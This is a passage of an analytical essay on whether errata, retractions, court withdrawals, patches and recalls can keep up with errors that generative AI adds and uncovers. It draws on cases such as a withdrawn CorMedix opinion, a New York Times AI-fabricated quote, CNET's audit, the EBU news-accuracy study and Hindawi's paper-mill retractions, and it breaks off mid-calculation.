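# Errata, retractions and recalls as a check on AI output at scale

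## How errors are corrected after publication

Newspapers, scientific journals, courts, software makers and product regulators all let work through knowing that some of it contains errors. Checking everything fully beforehand would cost too much and take too long, so they rely partly on fixing errors afterwards. A newspaper prints a correction, a journal retracts a paper, a court withdraws an opinion or fines a lawyer, a software maker ships a patch, and a manufacturer recalls a product. This works as long as the people who handle errors can keep up with the number that reach them. Generative AI (systems that write text or code on request) adds to that number by increasing the volume of new work and by uncovering faults in work already in use.

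A correction passes through six stages at any institution. Someone releases a flawed item, and someone notices the flaw (detection). The office responsible chooses which reports to take up first and which to leave (triage), then decides what to do about each one (decision). A published notice, a repair, or both follow. Finally, the correction has to reach the later work, copies and users to which the error has usually spread (propagation).

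### One court opinion from release to repair

On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the US district court in New Jersey published an opinion refusing to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the biopharmaceutical company CorMedix. Neals (2025) later explained in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research without permission. He wrote that his chambers had then docketed an early draft by mistake, before the usual review and citation checking.

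The losing side detected the errors after 22 days. Andrew Lichtman, a partner at Willkie Farr & Gallagher who represented CorMedix, wrote to the judge on July 22. His letter, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025), pointed to three cited cases whose outcomes the opinion had backwards and to numerous quotations that do not appear in the decisions cited for them. The opinion also attributed some invented quotations to the defendants, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*.

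Triage and decision together took a day. Neals verified the mistakes and withdrew the opinion on July 23, with a docket entry saying that the court had entered it in error but not describing the errors. Law360's *In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation* records a corrected opinion on August 19, 50 days after the original release. Lichtman had already warned in the letter that the same issues had come up in a parallel securities suit in the same district, where the parties were filing briefs about them. Neals wrote that he took the faulty text off the public docket so that nobody, including people representing themselves, would cite it in future cases.

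This case was easy because a party with money at stake had paid lawyers to read the opinion closely, the judge could withdraw it on his own authority, and court staff rewrote it at public expense. Most errors don't get such a close reading. Newspapers rely largely on the people a story describes to notice errors and complain, and editors then judge their own paper's work. In journals, outside investigators known as sleuths, many of them unpaid, often find the errors, while editors and publishers bear the cost of the inquiry. Security researchers look for faults in open-source software (code that anyone may use and inspect), volunteers who maintain the code write the repairs, and every user has to install them. In a product recall, the maker pays more of the cost. Elsewhere, the people who find an error seldom have the power to order a repair, and the search is seldom paid for by whoever released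 it.

How quickly an error is fixed depends partly on who has to fix it. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic described early results from a programme that uses its Claude models to find security faults in widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 faults in three weeks. Open-source projects moved more slowly. Anthropic attributed this mainly to the businesses repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually wait on volunteers.

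### Corrections, retractions, sanctions, patches and recalls

A correction, or erratum, is a published notice that fixes an error and leaves the work standing. Some publishers use different terms depending on who made the error. Cambridge University Press' *Corrections, retractions and removals for journals* uses "erratum" for the journal's mistakes and "corrigendum" for the author's. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, sets minimum standards in *Corrections and Version Control*. The journal should publish a notice that details the changes, post a new version, and archive the old ones, marked as superseded. Only errors of fact that someone should have recognised at the time qualify. Editors may decline to correct papers more than about ten years old, since authors and data can be hard to find.

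A retraction is a published notice that readers should no longer rely on a work. For a preprint, a paper posted before peer review, the equivalent is a withdrawal. Under ICMJE's guidance, an error calls for retraction if it invalidates the results and conclusions. ICMJE also allows retraction with republication when an honest mistake changed the main result but the underlying science appears valid and the revised paper passes a new review. The CorMedix opinion was handled similarly, except that a journal would have kept the old text available. Taking a text down prevents new reliance on it but makes it harder for people who have already relied on it to see what was wrong. Newsrooms face the same choice. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica removed a story two days after publication because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up, and replaced it with an editor's note,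 as reported in TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

Retractions can take far longer than that. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, revised its guidelines in 2025 and told editors to publish a retraction "as soon as possible" once convinced that a paper is seriously flawed. It set no deadline, saying that cases differ too much. In Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, Andrew Grey, a sleuth at the University of Auckland, called this too vague because a notice can take many months to appear even after the decision to retract. While an inquiry continues, COPE's guidelines let editors warn readers with a notice called an expression of concern.

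A sanction is a penalty that a court imposes on a lawyer or party, such as a fine or a referral for discipline. Its main purpose is to deter, and it does not by itself correct the error. A judge who fines a lawyer for citing a nonexistent case still has to deal with the filing. In the CorMedix matter, the error came from inside the court. Neals reported taking unspecified "appropriate action" over the intern's conduct and put a previously verbal ban on generative AI into writing.

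Patches and recalls exist to protect users. A patch is a change to released software that removes a fault. A recall is a maker's or regulator's action to repair, replace or remove a product already in use. For security faults, the repair comes before the public notice, the reverse of the order that journals follow, because a notice of an unrepaired fault also informs attackers. By convention, people who find a fault publish it 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. Some maintainers ship a repair and never publish a notice, which helps users who update automatically but leaves everyone else unaware that they need to update.

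### What a correction rate measures

The share of items that an institution corrects is the product of three quantities:

*correction rate = underlying error rate × detection probability × action probability*

The underlying error rate is the share of released items that contain an error, whether or not anyone has found it. Detection probability is the chance that someone who could report the error notices it. Action probability is the chance that a noticed error leads to a correction, retraction, sanction, patch or recall. Multiplying detection probability by action probability gives coverage, the share of flawed items that the institution corrects. This calculation is exact as long as nobody changes an item that contained no error.

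Suppose two publishers each release 1,000 items.

| | Publisher A | Publisher B |
|---|---|---|
| Items with errors | 400 (40%) | 20 (2%) |
| Coverage | 2.5% | 50% |
| Items corrected | 10 | 10 |
| Correction rate | 1% | 1% |
| Flawed items left uncorrected | 390 | 10 |

Publisher A leaves 39 times as many flawed items in circulation as the other publisher, but anyone who counts only correction notices will rate them as equal. Telling them apart requires an audit or a statistical estimate of unreported errors.

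American newspapers of the early 2000s were much like publisher A. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, collected 3,600 local stories from ten daily papers and asked a source named in each one to check it. About 69% replied. Slate reported that these sources found factual errors in 1,220 stories, roughly half of those checked, and that the papers had corrected 23 of them. Coverage was therefore 1.9% of the stories with errors, and the correction rate was just under 1% of the stories checked. Maier took the sources' word about the errors, and most were minor, such as an incorrect title or age, so the figures do not show that half of all stories misled their readers.

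Detection was not the only weak point. Of the sources, 130 said they had asked for a correction, and those requests led to four corrections. In *Our process for online corrections needs serious correcting*, Maier (2009) compared this record with surveys in which most American editors and reporters said that a correction "always" follows a detected error.

A rising count of corrections is just as hard to interpret. The New York Times averaged one a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate's columnist attributed the increase to the paper actively inviting complaints by email and a toll-free number. That is plausible, but the count would also have risen if the paper had become more careless.

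The identity also depends on what counts as an error. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 model and ran it over 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them, typically in a formula or derivation. It flagged mistakes that might affect a paper's results or their interpretation in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue. The same evidence could therefore give a journal an error rate near 100% or near 30%, and comparisons between years are of little use if the definition of an error has changed.

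### How AI adds to the load

AI increases the number of items to check. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), which drew on 2.1 million preprints, found that scientists who began drafting with language models went on to post between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on field and background. Three economists, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, objected that the study dated adoption to the first month in which a detector flagged an author's abstract. By definition, the month before had no flagged papers, which made its output unusually low. Output would then appear to rise even if the software had no effect.

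Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) that the distortion is real but too small to explain the pattern. They identified LLM adopters from 2023 papers and compared those authors' output in the first halves of 2022 and 2024. Output had risen by 17% or 25%, depending on how strictly they set the detector. That comparison has no control group from the same period. A more conservative design, which counted future adopters among the controls, gave an increase of about 7%. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that language models caused the increase. The lower figures seem safer to plan around, and even they mean more papers for an editorial workforce that has no obvious reason to grow at the same pace.

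AI also finds more faults in existing items. Human reviewers examined 316 of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues' checker had flagged and confirmed 263 (83%). The checker caught only 60% of the errors researchers planted in a separate test, so it probably missed many real ones. The same effect appears on a larger scale in software. In the year to November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) logged 37,966 candidate security faults that its models had found in open-source code. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94% valid. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, some of which Anthropic sent without independent review, and had patched 629 of the faults.

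Those figures come from Anthropic, which makes the models, and the patch count lags because many reports were recent and Anthropic may not know of every unannounced fix. Still, the numbers fall steeply from one step to the next, and Anthropic says human triage limits how many faults it can report.

Both effects fall on the same people. Open-source maintainers were already receiving a flood of poor AI-written bug reports when the genuine findings began to arrive, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A worthless report takes a maintainer about as much effort as a valid one until someone works out which is which.

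AI may take over part of this work too. Bianchi and colleagues used a second model to filter out false alarms, and their system proposed correct fixes for 76% of the mistakes it identified. If such tools prove reliable, they could speed up triage and repair as well as detection. But an author still has to accept the fix, and an editor has to decide whether it calls for a correction or a retraction and publish the notice.

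### Three tests of keeping up

Correction after release keeps up with AI if coverage does not fall, lag (the time from an error's release to its correction) does not grow, and corrections reach the people who relied on the error. An institution can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them.

Coverage can fall while the number of corrections rises. If publisher B's flawed items doubled from 20 to 40 and its corrections rose from 10 to 12, its coverage would drop from 50% to 30%. The test is also lenient, because a publisher that doubles its output while keeping its error rate and coverage steady passes, even though it leaves twice as many errors uncorrected.

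The average time to correct an error can understate the delay, because it covers only errors that someone has corrected. In 2009 the Washington Post's ombudsman, Andy Alexander, found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few from 2004. None would have counted towards the paper's average until an editor dealt with it. The same caution applies to Anthropic's statement in May 2026 that a serious fault took two weeks to patch on average, when maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious faults reported to them. If reports arrive faster than one stage of the correction process can handle them, the wait grows for as long as that continues.

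Reach is the hardest of the three to measure. Cambridge University Press makes its notices free to read and links each notice and its article to each other, which helps readers who return to the journal's site but not those who work from a saved copy. A patch protects users only once they install it, and Anthropic's count of patched faults does not include installations. In the CorMedix case, the people most exposed were lawyers in the same district, some of whom were already arguing over the faulty opinion. A newspaper has no comparable list of people who read and believed a story.

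## Newspaper corrections

On April 14, 2026, the New York Times published an article about Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, securing a majority government. In it, Canada bureau chief Matina Stevis-Gridneff quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling members of his party who had defected to Carney's Liberals "turncoats" and telling them to resign. Poilievre had not said this. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation from a speech.

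According to Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, a reader named Iris questioned the quotation on April 15, a day after the article was published. Iris had looked through Poilievre's March speeches without finding it, and replied to Stevis-Gridneff's post on the social network Bluesky to ask where it came from. The Times corrected the article on May 1, 17 days after publishing it. A spokesperson explained the delay by saying that the reporter was not a regular Bluesky user. Nearly all of the delay therefore came after a reader had noticed the problem, while the query apparently went unread. The false quotation also ran on page A7 of the print edition, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, and editing the web page could not change those copies.

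In a notice at the foot of the article, the Times told readers that AI had presented a summary as a quotation and that the reporter should have checked the tool's output. In a further sentence, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the paper acknowledged that Poilievre did not call the defectors turncoats in the April speech that it now quotes. Most papers used to explain less in their corrections. Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* reported that Bugeja and Peterson, two journalism scholars at Iowa State University, examined printed corrections and found that only 30% specified when the error happened and very few described how.

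A Times spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's latest public remarks, and that the tool had returned a supposed transcript along with links to a video of a speech, so the reporter could have checked the quotation. The spokesperson would not name the tool or say whether Times journalists may publish AI-written text once they have checked it. In the notice, the Times blamed the reporter, although its AI policy also requires editors to review such material.

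A more important question is whether the same method had produced other false quotations. In March 2026 the Times had dropped a freelance book reviewer whose AI tool copied material from a Guardian review, and told readers it had found no problems in his earlier reviews. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases in the trade publication Press Gazette, quotes from both notices. The quoted parts of the Poilievre notice do not mention any check of the bureau chief's other articles.

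### What a full review finds

In November 2022 the technology news site CNET began using an AI engine it had built to draft explainers on personal finance, and by January 2023 it had published 77 of them. Editors wrote the outlines and revised the drafts. The editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, told readers that an editor with expertise in the subject had fact-checked every one.

Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) lists three mistakes in one of the articles, an explainer on compound interest. One was that a saver who deposits $10,000 at 3% will earn $10,300 in the first year, rather than $300. CNET corrected all three, along with a fourth that its own staff had apparently found, and added a note about an ongoing review to almost all the other AI-written articles.

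Guglielmo later announced the results of what she called a full audit. CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* noted that she wrote that a "small number" of articles had needed substantial correction but gave no total. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reported that 41 of the 77 articles, or 53%, carried corrections.

That percentage describes only CNET's engine, which predates today's models and wrote one kind of article for one team of editors. The 41 also include articles with incomplete company names, vague wording or phrases too close to another site's, flaws that many newspapers would never correct. The 77 articles made up only about 1% of what CNET published in those months. Guglielmo did not report a similar audit of the other 99%, so nobody can say whether articles written by people would have done better.

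CNET corrected one article after an outside complaint and 40 more after its own review. If the review caught every flawed article, complaints had caught 2.4% of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the oldest articles had been online for only about two months and the review cut short the time readers had to object. But the reviewers belonged to the newsroom that had originally approved the articles, so there may have been more than 41 flawed articles.

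Later reviews have followed the same pattern. Tobitt reports that Business Insider learned in 2025 that a freelance contributor had lied about their identity in two essays. It then widened its search and removed 38 essays in all because it doubted who had written them or whether they were true. In the Netherlands, Menno van den Bos of the newspaper NRC checked 53 blog posts by Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the paper, and found that 15 contained quotations he could not verify. Vandermeersch admitted that he had realised months earlier that two articles contained quotations made up by AI but had not corrected them.

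Each of these reviews began because someone had found a bad case, so the results do not describe news articles in general. To estimate the errors across all articles, an editor would have to check a random sample, which takes less work than a full review.

### Error rates before AI

CNET's 53% looks less unusual beside the record of newspapers written entirely by people. In Maier's corrections study, ten American papers corrected under 2% of the stories that sources had found factually wrong. The study grew out of a larger accuracy survey that he ran with Philip Meyer. Their researchers clipped every local, bylined story from the front, metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had about 400 from a paper, then sent a questionnaire to the first person in each story who had first-hand knowledge of the events. According to Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go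 uncorrected* (2007), they mailed no questionnaires until the batch was complete, so that reporters would not learn that anyone was checking their work.

The questionnaire separated factual errors, such as a wrong name or figure, from subjective ones, such as an omission or misplaced emphasis. In a summary of Maier's 2005 paper, Jonathan Stray reports that 61% of stories had an error of either kind and 48% had a factual error. Stray says the survey covered 14 newspapers, whereas Maier, in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, wrote of 22 newspapers and a rate just over 59%.

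Both versions were in line with earlier work. Seven smaller American surveys between 1936 and 1999 used roughly the same method and found errors in 41% to 60% of stories. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl repeated the exercise in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, where sources reported factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories and 52% of Italian ones. People in the news have their own interests, but they are well placed to spot a wrong name, date or job title. Maier asked the people in the stories, CNET asked its own editors, and the two counted different things, so comparing their results doesn't show that CNET's tool was as accurate as a reporter.

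The ten newspapers in the corrections study had similarly low correction rates. Sources had listed 2,615 factual errors, and the paper with the highest rate corrected only 4.2% of its flawed stories, according to Slate. Only about 11% of the sources who found an error had told the paper. In the larger survey, sources who didn't report an error often thought it was too small to matter. Others expected a correction to do little good or feared that the paper would retaliate.

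Complaining made little difference. The papers corrected 3.1% of the stories that drew a complaint and 1.7% of the other flawed ones, and there were so few corrections that the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of Maier's possible explanations, as listed by Newswatch, are that sources may have told the wrong person, journalists may have ignored them, or the two sides may have disagreed about whether there was an error. The reader who queried the Poilievre quotation wrote to the right person and still waited 16 days.

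Newspaper corrections seem to have been limited more by attention than by labour. Maier reports that National Public Radio (NPR), the US broadcaster, adopted a stricter corrections policy in 2008 and then posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. The Washington Post reduced its backlog of correction requests after calling in 30 editors and other staff for retraining. Both organisations evidently had spare capacity to make corrections. It is less certain that newsrooms still do, since Maier was already warning in 2009 that nobody had measured how staff cuts and round-the-clock publishing affected accuracy.

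### What published corrections leave out

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) requires its members to correct every known mistake other than typing and grammar errors, and to explain the circumstances of any substantial one. *Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, examined the websites of all 62 members. Between January 1, 2024, and October 15, 2025, 42 members published a total of 490 corrections, and 19 published none.

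The researchers classified a random sample of 299 of these corrections. They counted 235 (78.6%) as minor, of which 171 were small factual fixes or updates that didn't change the conclusion and 64 dealt with typing or style. Another 56 (18.7%) changed a fact-check's verdict or the method behind it. If the sample is representative, the whole network published about 92 of these serious corrections in 21 months.

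In 112 cases (37.5%), the fact-checkers gave no cause for the error or update, and in about two thirds they did not make clear who was responsible. They named the individual journalist as responsible in only two cases. Just over a third of the fixes came within 24 hours of publication, and about a quarter came a week or more after. Most members did not clearly distinguish corrections, which fix errors, from updates, which may only add news, so a reader who sees "updated" at the top of one of their pages can't tell whether the earlier version was wrong.

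These figures describe only the notices, not the underlying errors. A large share of minor fixes could mean that fact-checkers rarely make serious mistakes, or that they correct small ones more readily because doing so has no downside for them. The 19 members without corrections are equally hard to interpret. The typical member published fewer than one correction per 100 fact-checks, which is close to the rate at Maier's newspapers, but the similarity doesn't show how accurate the fact-checkers are. The researchers also relied on Google Translate for many of the sites, so they may have misread some notices.

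Brautović and colleagues found that members that published more fact-checks did not have a noticeably lower or higher correction rate. They take this to mean that more output does not necessarily bring more corrections. But if the rate is unrelated to output, the number of corrections should on average grow with output. The result is mildly reassuring, because busier organisations do not seem to correct a smaller share of their work. However, it comes from comparing different organisations at one time, so it does not show what happens when one of them suddenly doubles its output with AI.

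### AI text and silent edits

A 2025 study found AI-written text in about 9% of US newspaper articles. This figure indicates how often readers encounter such text, not how often it is wrong. It still matters for corrections because AI and reporters typically make different mistakes. A reader who knows that a reporter typed up an interview may watch for a misspelled name, but has little reason to suspect that the quotes were invented.

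Papers disclose their use of AI unevenly. Cleveland.com publishes some articles under the byline "Express Desk", whose biography mentions AI tools and review by staff. In September 2026 one of its reporters found her name on an article she had neither written nor seen, published while she was on her honeymoon. The site changed the byline to the Express Desk and added a note. In August 2026 the Financial Times put a disclaimer on a Harvard professor's column because he had used AI to condense it. The Wall Street Journal's opinion editor defended an undisclosed AI-written column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, arguing that the opinion was genuine.

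McClatchy, a US newspaper chain, has an AI tool called the Content Scaling Agent that turns its reporters' work into versions for different audiences. In April 2026 the company's Sacramento Bee used it to produce an article about women who had accused Eric Swalwell, a congressman who later resigned, of sexual assault. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different accusers. The reporters behind the original story had reviewed the new version, as McClatchy requires, but missed the mistake.

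A McClatchy newspaper deleted a line from an article after someone noticed it, but did not publish a correction. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) calls this an apparent breach of McClatchy's own policy. Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, said that reporters had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor had changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Whatever the reason, people who had read the first version had no way to learn that it had changed, and a count of corrections would miss the change. CJR also points out that reporters using the AI tool now have to check machine-written copy against their notes for mistakes they would not have made themselves.

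News sites were silently removing errors before they used AI. Maier's 2009 article cites the journalist Craig Silverman's complaint that they often "scrub" their errors. Tobitt's list includes more recent examples. In May 2026 the Telegraph removed a paragraph in which a chatbot appeared to be offering extra subheadings for a story about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and declined to comment. Two months later Bristol Live deleted what looked like a ChatGPT reply from the end of a Facebook post.

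By mid-October 2026 Tobitt had listed 33 cases, 21 of them from that year. These figures don't establish a surge, because a case is listed only after someone discovers it, and Press Gazette started the list after many of the incidents had happened. The entries also vary widely in size. One is the Bristol Live post, while another covers almost 100 articles that an Iran-based operation placed in about a dozen outlets under false names. Some, including the Druckenmiller column, involve no reported factual error. The list can't be used to calculate an error rate, because there is no total number of AI-assisted articles to divide by.

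The tracker is more useful as a record of how cases come to light, which a surprising number did through carelessness or luck. Leftover chatbot text exposed some, and editors at Wired and the Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of contributors over their payment details. Science magazine took three months to discover that it had published an impersonator of the journalist Caroline Williams, and did so only after seeing the real Williams's warnings online. A more careful user would leave fewer such clues, so the undiscovered cases probably look different from those on the list.

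Corrections and removals also spread less reliably than the articles did. After OpenAI exposed the Iranian operation, the Port St Joe Star in Florida took down a column the operation had placed there, but what appears to be the same column was still live at the nearby Apalachicola Times when Tobitt updated the list. Being published once can also help a fake contributor get accepted elsewhere. The Canadian magazine Policy Options accepted an article by "Daniel Robson", an apparently AI-generated persona, partly because other publications had already printed the name. Its editor, Les Perreaux, called this a "trust cascade".

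### Answers from AI assistants

Newspapers can attach a correction to the page that contained the error. An AI assistant writes each answer for one person, and usually nobody else sees it, so mistakes are hard for outsiders to detect and the company has no common text to correct in public. The company can improve the product so that the next answer is right, but the people who received the wrong one don't normally hear about it.

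This affects a growing audience. The annual survey of news habits by the Reuters Institute at Oxford found that 7% of online news consumers used AI assistants for news in 2025, and its 2026 figure for chatbots was 10%. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports a higher figure for Britain, from a survey by the regulator Ofcom.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of AI assistants' answers about news and current affairs. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. Like CNET's audit, the test did not depend on complaints.

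The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. According to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, 31% had sourcing problems and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did by far the worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the sample, the other three had significant problems in about 35% of their answers on average.

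The 20% figure is a better measure of how often an assistant gets the news wrong, because an answer with a missing or unsuitable source may still be true. The judges had an interest in the outcome. They worked for broadcasters whose reporting the assistants draw on, and the EBU (2025) used the results to press regulators for stronger enforcement. This is a good reason for an independent group to repeat the study, though the judges' interest hardly explains the invented details.

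The products have changed since then. By October 2025 the researchers had already seen some improvement over the results of a smaller BBC study from that February, and the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the October figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

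In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives one example, a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false claims and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. Well-known propaganda is probably an easier test than everyday news, because journalists have often debunked it already and an assistant can find their work.

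Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got their facts right but misjudged the context, in ways that could lend credibility to conspiracy theories. That kind of error would be hard to fix with an ordinary correction, even if there were somewhere to print it, because no single statement is false. Answers can also change without notice. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, called the first report from its chatbot benchmark *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. A newspaper that fixed an article overnight should print a correction for its Sunday readers, but chatbot users would usually have to ask the question again to discover that the answer had changed.

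## Retractions of paper-mill articles

Scientific journals have to deal with organised fraud as well as honest mistakes. Much of this fraud is the work of paper mills, businesses that produce research articles or arrange their publication for paying customers. In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), the publisher MDPI sorted the retractions of 2025 by their most serious cause and attributed 43% to paper mills or compromised peer review. Manipulated citations accounted for 23%, and manipulated images or data for 15%. These shares are approximate, because many notices give several causes and some are deliberately vague for legal reasons.

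### What a paper mill sells

A paper mill's basic product is a place in the list of authors. The customer pays to be named on a manuscript somebody else wrote, often with fabricated or stolen data, and can show the publication to an employer who promotes staff based on how much they publish. Demand can be high. In a survey of medical residents at hospitals in southwest China, 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, let other people write papers for them, or written papers for others (cited in Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025, *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*).

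Some businesses also guarantee publication. The Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA) lists on its website the journals where it can place an article. Richardson and colleagues found from archived copies of the site that the list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. After the citation database Scopus dropped a group of these journals in 2020 and 2021, ARDA took them off the list and added new ones.

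Paper mills often get articles published through special issues, which are themed collections run by a guest editor. Flintoft, MacCallum and colleagues (2023) describe the method from the point of view of their employer, the publisher Wiley, in *Tackling publication manipulation at scale*. The mill invents or steals a researcher's identity, or pays a real researcher, and proposes a special issue on a topic broad enough to take almost anything. It then submits manuscripts that look plausible to non-specialists, supplies its own reviewers, and has the guest editor accept the papers. Peer review can't then stop the fraud, because the mill controls both the editor and the reviewers.

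### How a journal retracts an article

A retraction usually starts with a complaint. A reader may write to the editor or post a comment on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers. The journal looks into the concern, asks the authors to respond, and sometimes waits for their university to investigate. If the editor decides to retract the paper, the journal publishes a notice explaining why.

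COPE's 2025 guidelines list things that should not hold up a retraction, which gives a good idea of what causes delays. According to Retraction Watch, a news site that also runs the main database of retractions, these include slow replies from authors or universities, a critical letter the journal has yet to publish, and an unfinished university investigation. Andrew Grey, the sleuth who criticised the lack of a deadline, wanted COPE to say more clearly that journals can usually decide without the university's findings.

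Some journals also take years to open an inquiry, or to act on a university's report after receiving it. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* linked to a case that Elsevier, the largest scientific publisher, was still investigating a year after plagiarism allegations and an author's request for retraction.

COPE advises journals to publish an expression of concern when a credible concern will take several months to resolve. If nobody can settle the matter, the notice can stay permanently.

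COPE's guidelines should make mill articles easier to deal with. They recommend retraction when nobody can verify who wrote an article, or when the authors concealed the involvement of a mill or of AI. An editor can therefore act on the deception alone, which helps because invented results can look reasonable and another laboratory could take months to show that they are false.

### The discovery at Hindawi

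Wiley bought Hindawi, an open-access publisher, in 2021. In April 2022 the chief editor of a Hindawi journal raised concerns about papers in one special issue. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) quotes Richard Bennett, a Hindawi vice president, on the inquiry that followed. Staff found suspicious reviewers elsewhere in the same journal, then used new software to check all reviewing activity and found the same people at other Hindawi journals. Some reviews shared identical passages, a few people had reviewed a great many papers, and some reviewers had replied extremely quickly. By the end of September the team had chosen 511 articles in 16 journals for retraction, based on reviewer activity alone.

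Outsiders also noticed the manipulation, perhaps before the publishers did. *Tackling publication manipulation at scale* says that independent researchers began to see signs of large-scale manipulation around the same time as Hindawi's staff. *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, a highly critical account, maintains that public reports of obvious mill activity came before either publisher took notice. Sleuths could spot nonsensical text and irrelevant references in the published articles, but only the publisher could see who had reviewed each article and how long they took.

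Hindawi stopped publishing special issues on October 14, 2022. The following April, Wiley began retracting about 1,200 more articles and expected to finish within a few months, according to the *Wiley statement* (2023). By December, Hindawi had retracted more than 8,000 articles that year. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023) reports that this was more than all publishers combined had retracted in any previous year. Wiley estimated the lost revenue at $35 million to $40 million for the financial year and decided to drop the Hindawi name. It has now retracted over 11,000 papers from the former Hindawi journals, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley journal retracts over 200 more papers*.

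### Retracting articles in batches

Normally, a journal's own editors investigate a suspect article with help from the publisher, but at Hindawi the best evidence came from patterns across many journals. For example, a short, vague review that proves very little by itself is hard to explain innocently when it is attached to dozens of papers.

Between January and March 2023, Wiley and Hindawi developed a central procedure for assessing articles. Contractors with PhDs completed a questionnaire on each article, checking for subjects outside the journal's scope, inconsistent descriptions of the research, data statements that did not fit the study, inappropriate citations, meaningless text and manipulated peer review. At least two people assessed every article, and a third settled disagreements. Each article received a score based on the answers, and Hindawi retracted those that reached a set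 threshold.

The new procedure's main benefit was speed. Hindawi had needed about five months to get from the first editor's concern to a list of 511 articles, but it retracted over 8,000 in 2023, most of them presumably under the new procedure. Assessing articles together also exposed guest editors who had handled many bad papers, and Hindawi barred several hundred of them from editing for its journals or publishing in them.

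It is harder to be fair to authors at this pace. An honest researcher can submit to a special issue without knowing that its editor is corrupt, and a score based partly on reviewers' behavior may count against a sound paper. COPE now recommends offering authors who took no part in the fraud a new review before the retraction notice appears. HighWire Press' *Research Integrity and the Challenges of Mass Retractions* describes how one publisher tried to preserve authors' right to reply in what it called a "retraction factory". The publisher sent every author a standard letter in the first week, tracked responses and bounced emails, and contacted authors at least twice before retracting anything.

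Readers also learn less from batch notices. Hindawi used standard wording, partly to save time and partly to avoid showing mills how it had caught them. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) found that the database entries for 92% of Hindawi's retractions mention problems with the results or conclusions, and 90% mention a third party. The standard wording probably explains much of this uniformity. A scientist who relied on one of these articles can't tell from the notice whether the data were invented or only the peer review was rigged.

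### Suspect articles and retractions

Retraction counts do not show how many mill articles are still in circulation. In a study published in PNAS in August 2025, Richardson, Luís Amaral and their colleagues addressed this question by combining several lists of suspected mill articles compiled by specialists. The specialists typically look for unexpected similarities, such as shared content, between articles in different journals. The combined list contained 32,786 articles. The researchers compared the growth in suspect articles with the growth in retracted articles, articles with PubPeer comments, and the scientific literature as a whole.

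| Type of article | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Suspected mill articles | 1.5 years |
| Retracted articles | 3.3 years |
| Articles with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years |
| All scientific articles | 15.0 years |

The first two doubling times determine how quickly retractions are falling behind. After *t* years, the number of suspect articles per retracted article has grown by a factor of

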